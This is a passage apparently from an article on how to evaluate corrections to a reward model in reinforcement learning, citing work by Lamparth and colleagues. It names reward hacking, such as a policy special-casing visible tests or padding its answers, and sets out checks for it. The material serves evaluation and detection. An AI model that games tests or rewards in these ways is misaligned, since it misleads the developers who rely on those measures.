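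- Success on hidden tests, alongside success on the visible ones. Someone should also read a sample of the failing programs to tell special cases from honest bugs.

Developers should compare these numbers with those for the model before reinforcement learning and those for a policy trained for equally long on the uncorrected reward. Without the second comparison, they can't tell whether the correction or the training caused a change. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend repeating the test with a reference model from a different family, because the outcome depends on the reference model's behaviour.

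They also advise reporting the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction. If a correction halves every difference between rewards, the policy behaves as if the KL penalty had doubled, even though the reward model ranks answers just as accurately as before. The policy might then pad its answers less only because it learned less.

The true reward also needs more than one measure. If Lamparth's group had relied on MMLU alone, the policy with the strongest penalty would have looked like a success, because its answers were shorter and its MMLU accuracy did not fall.
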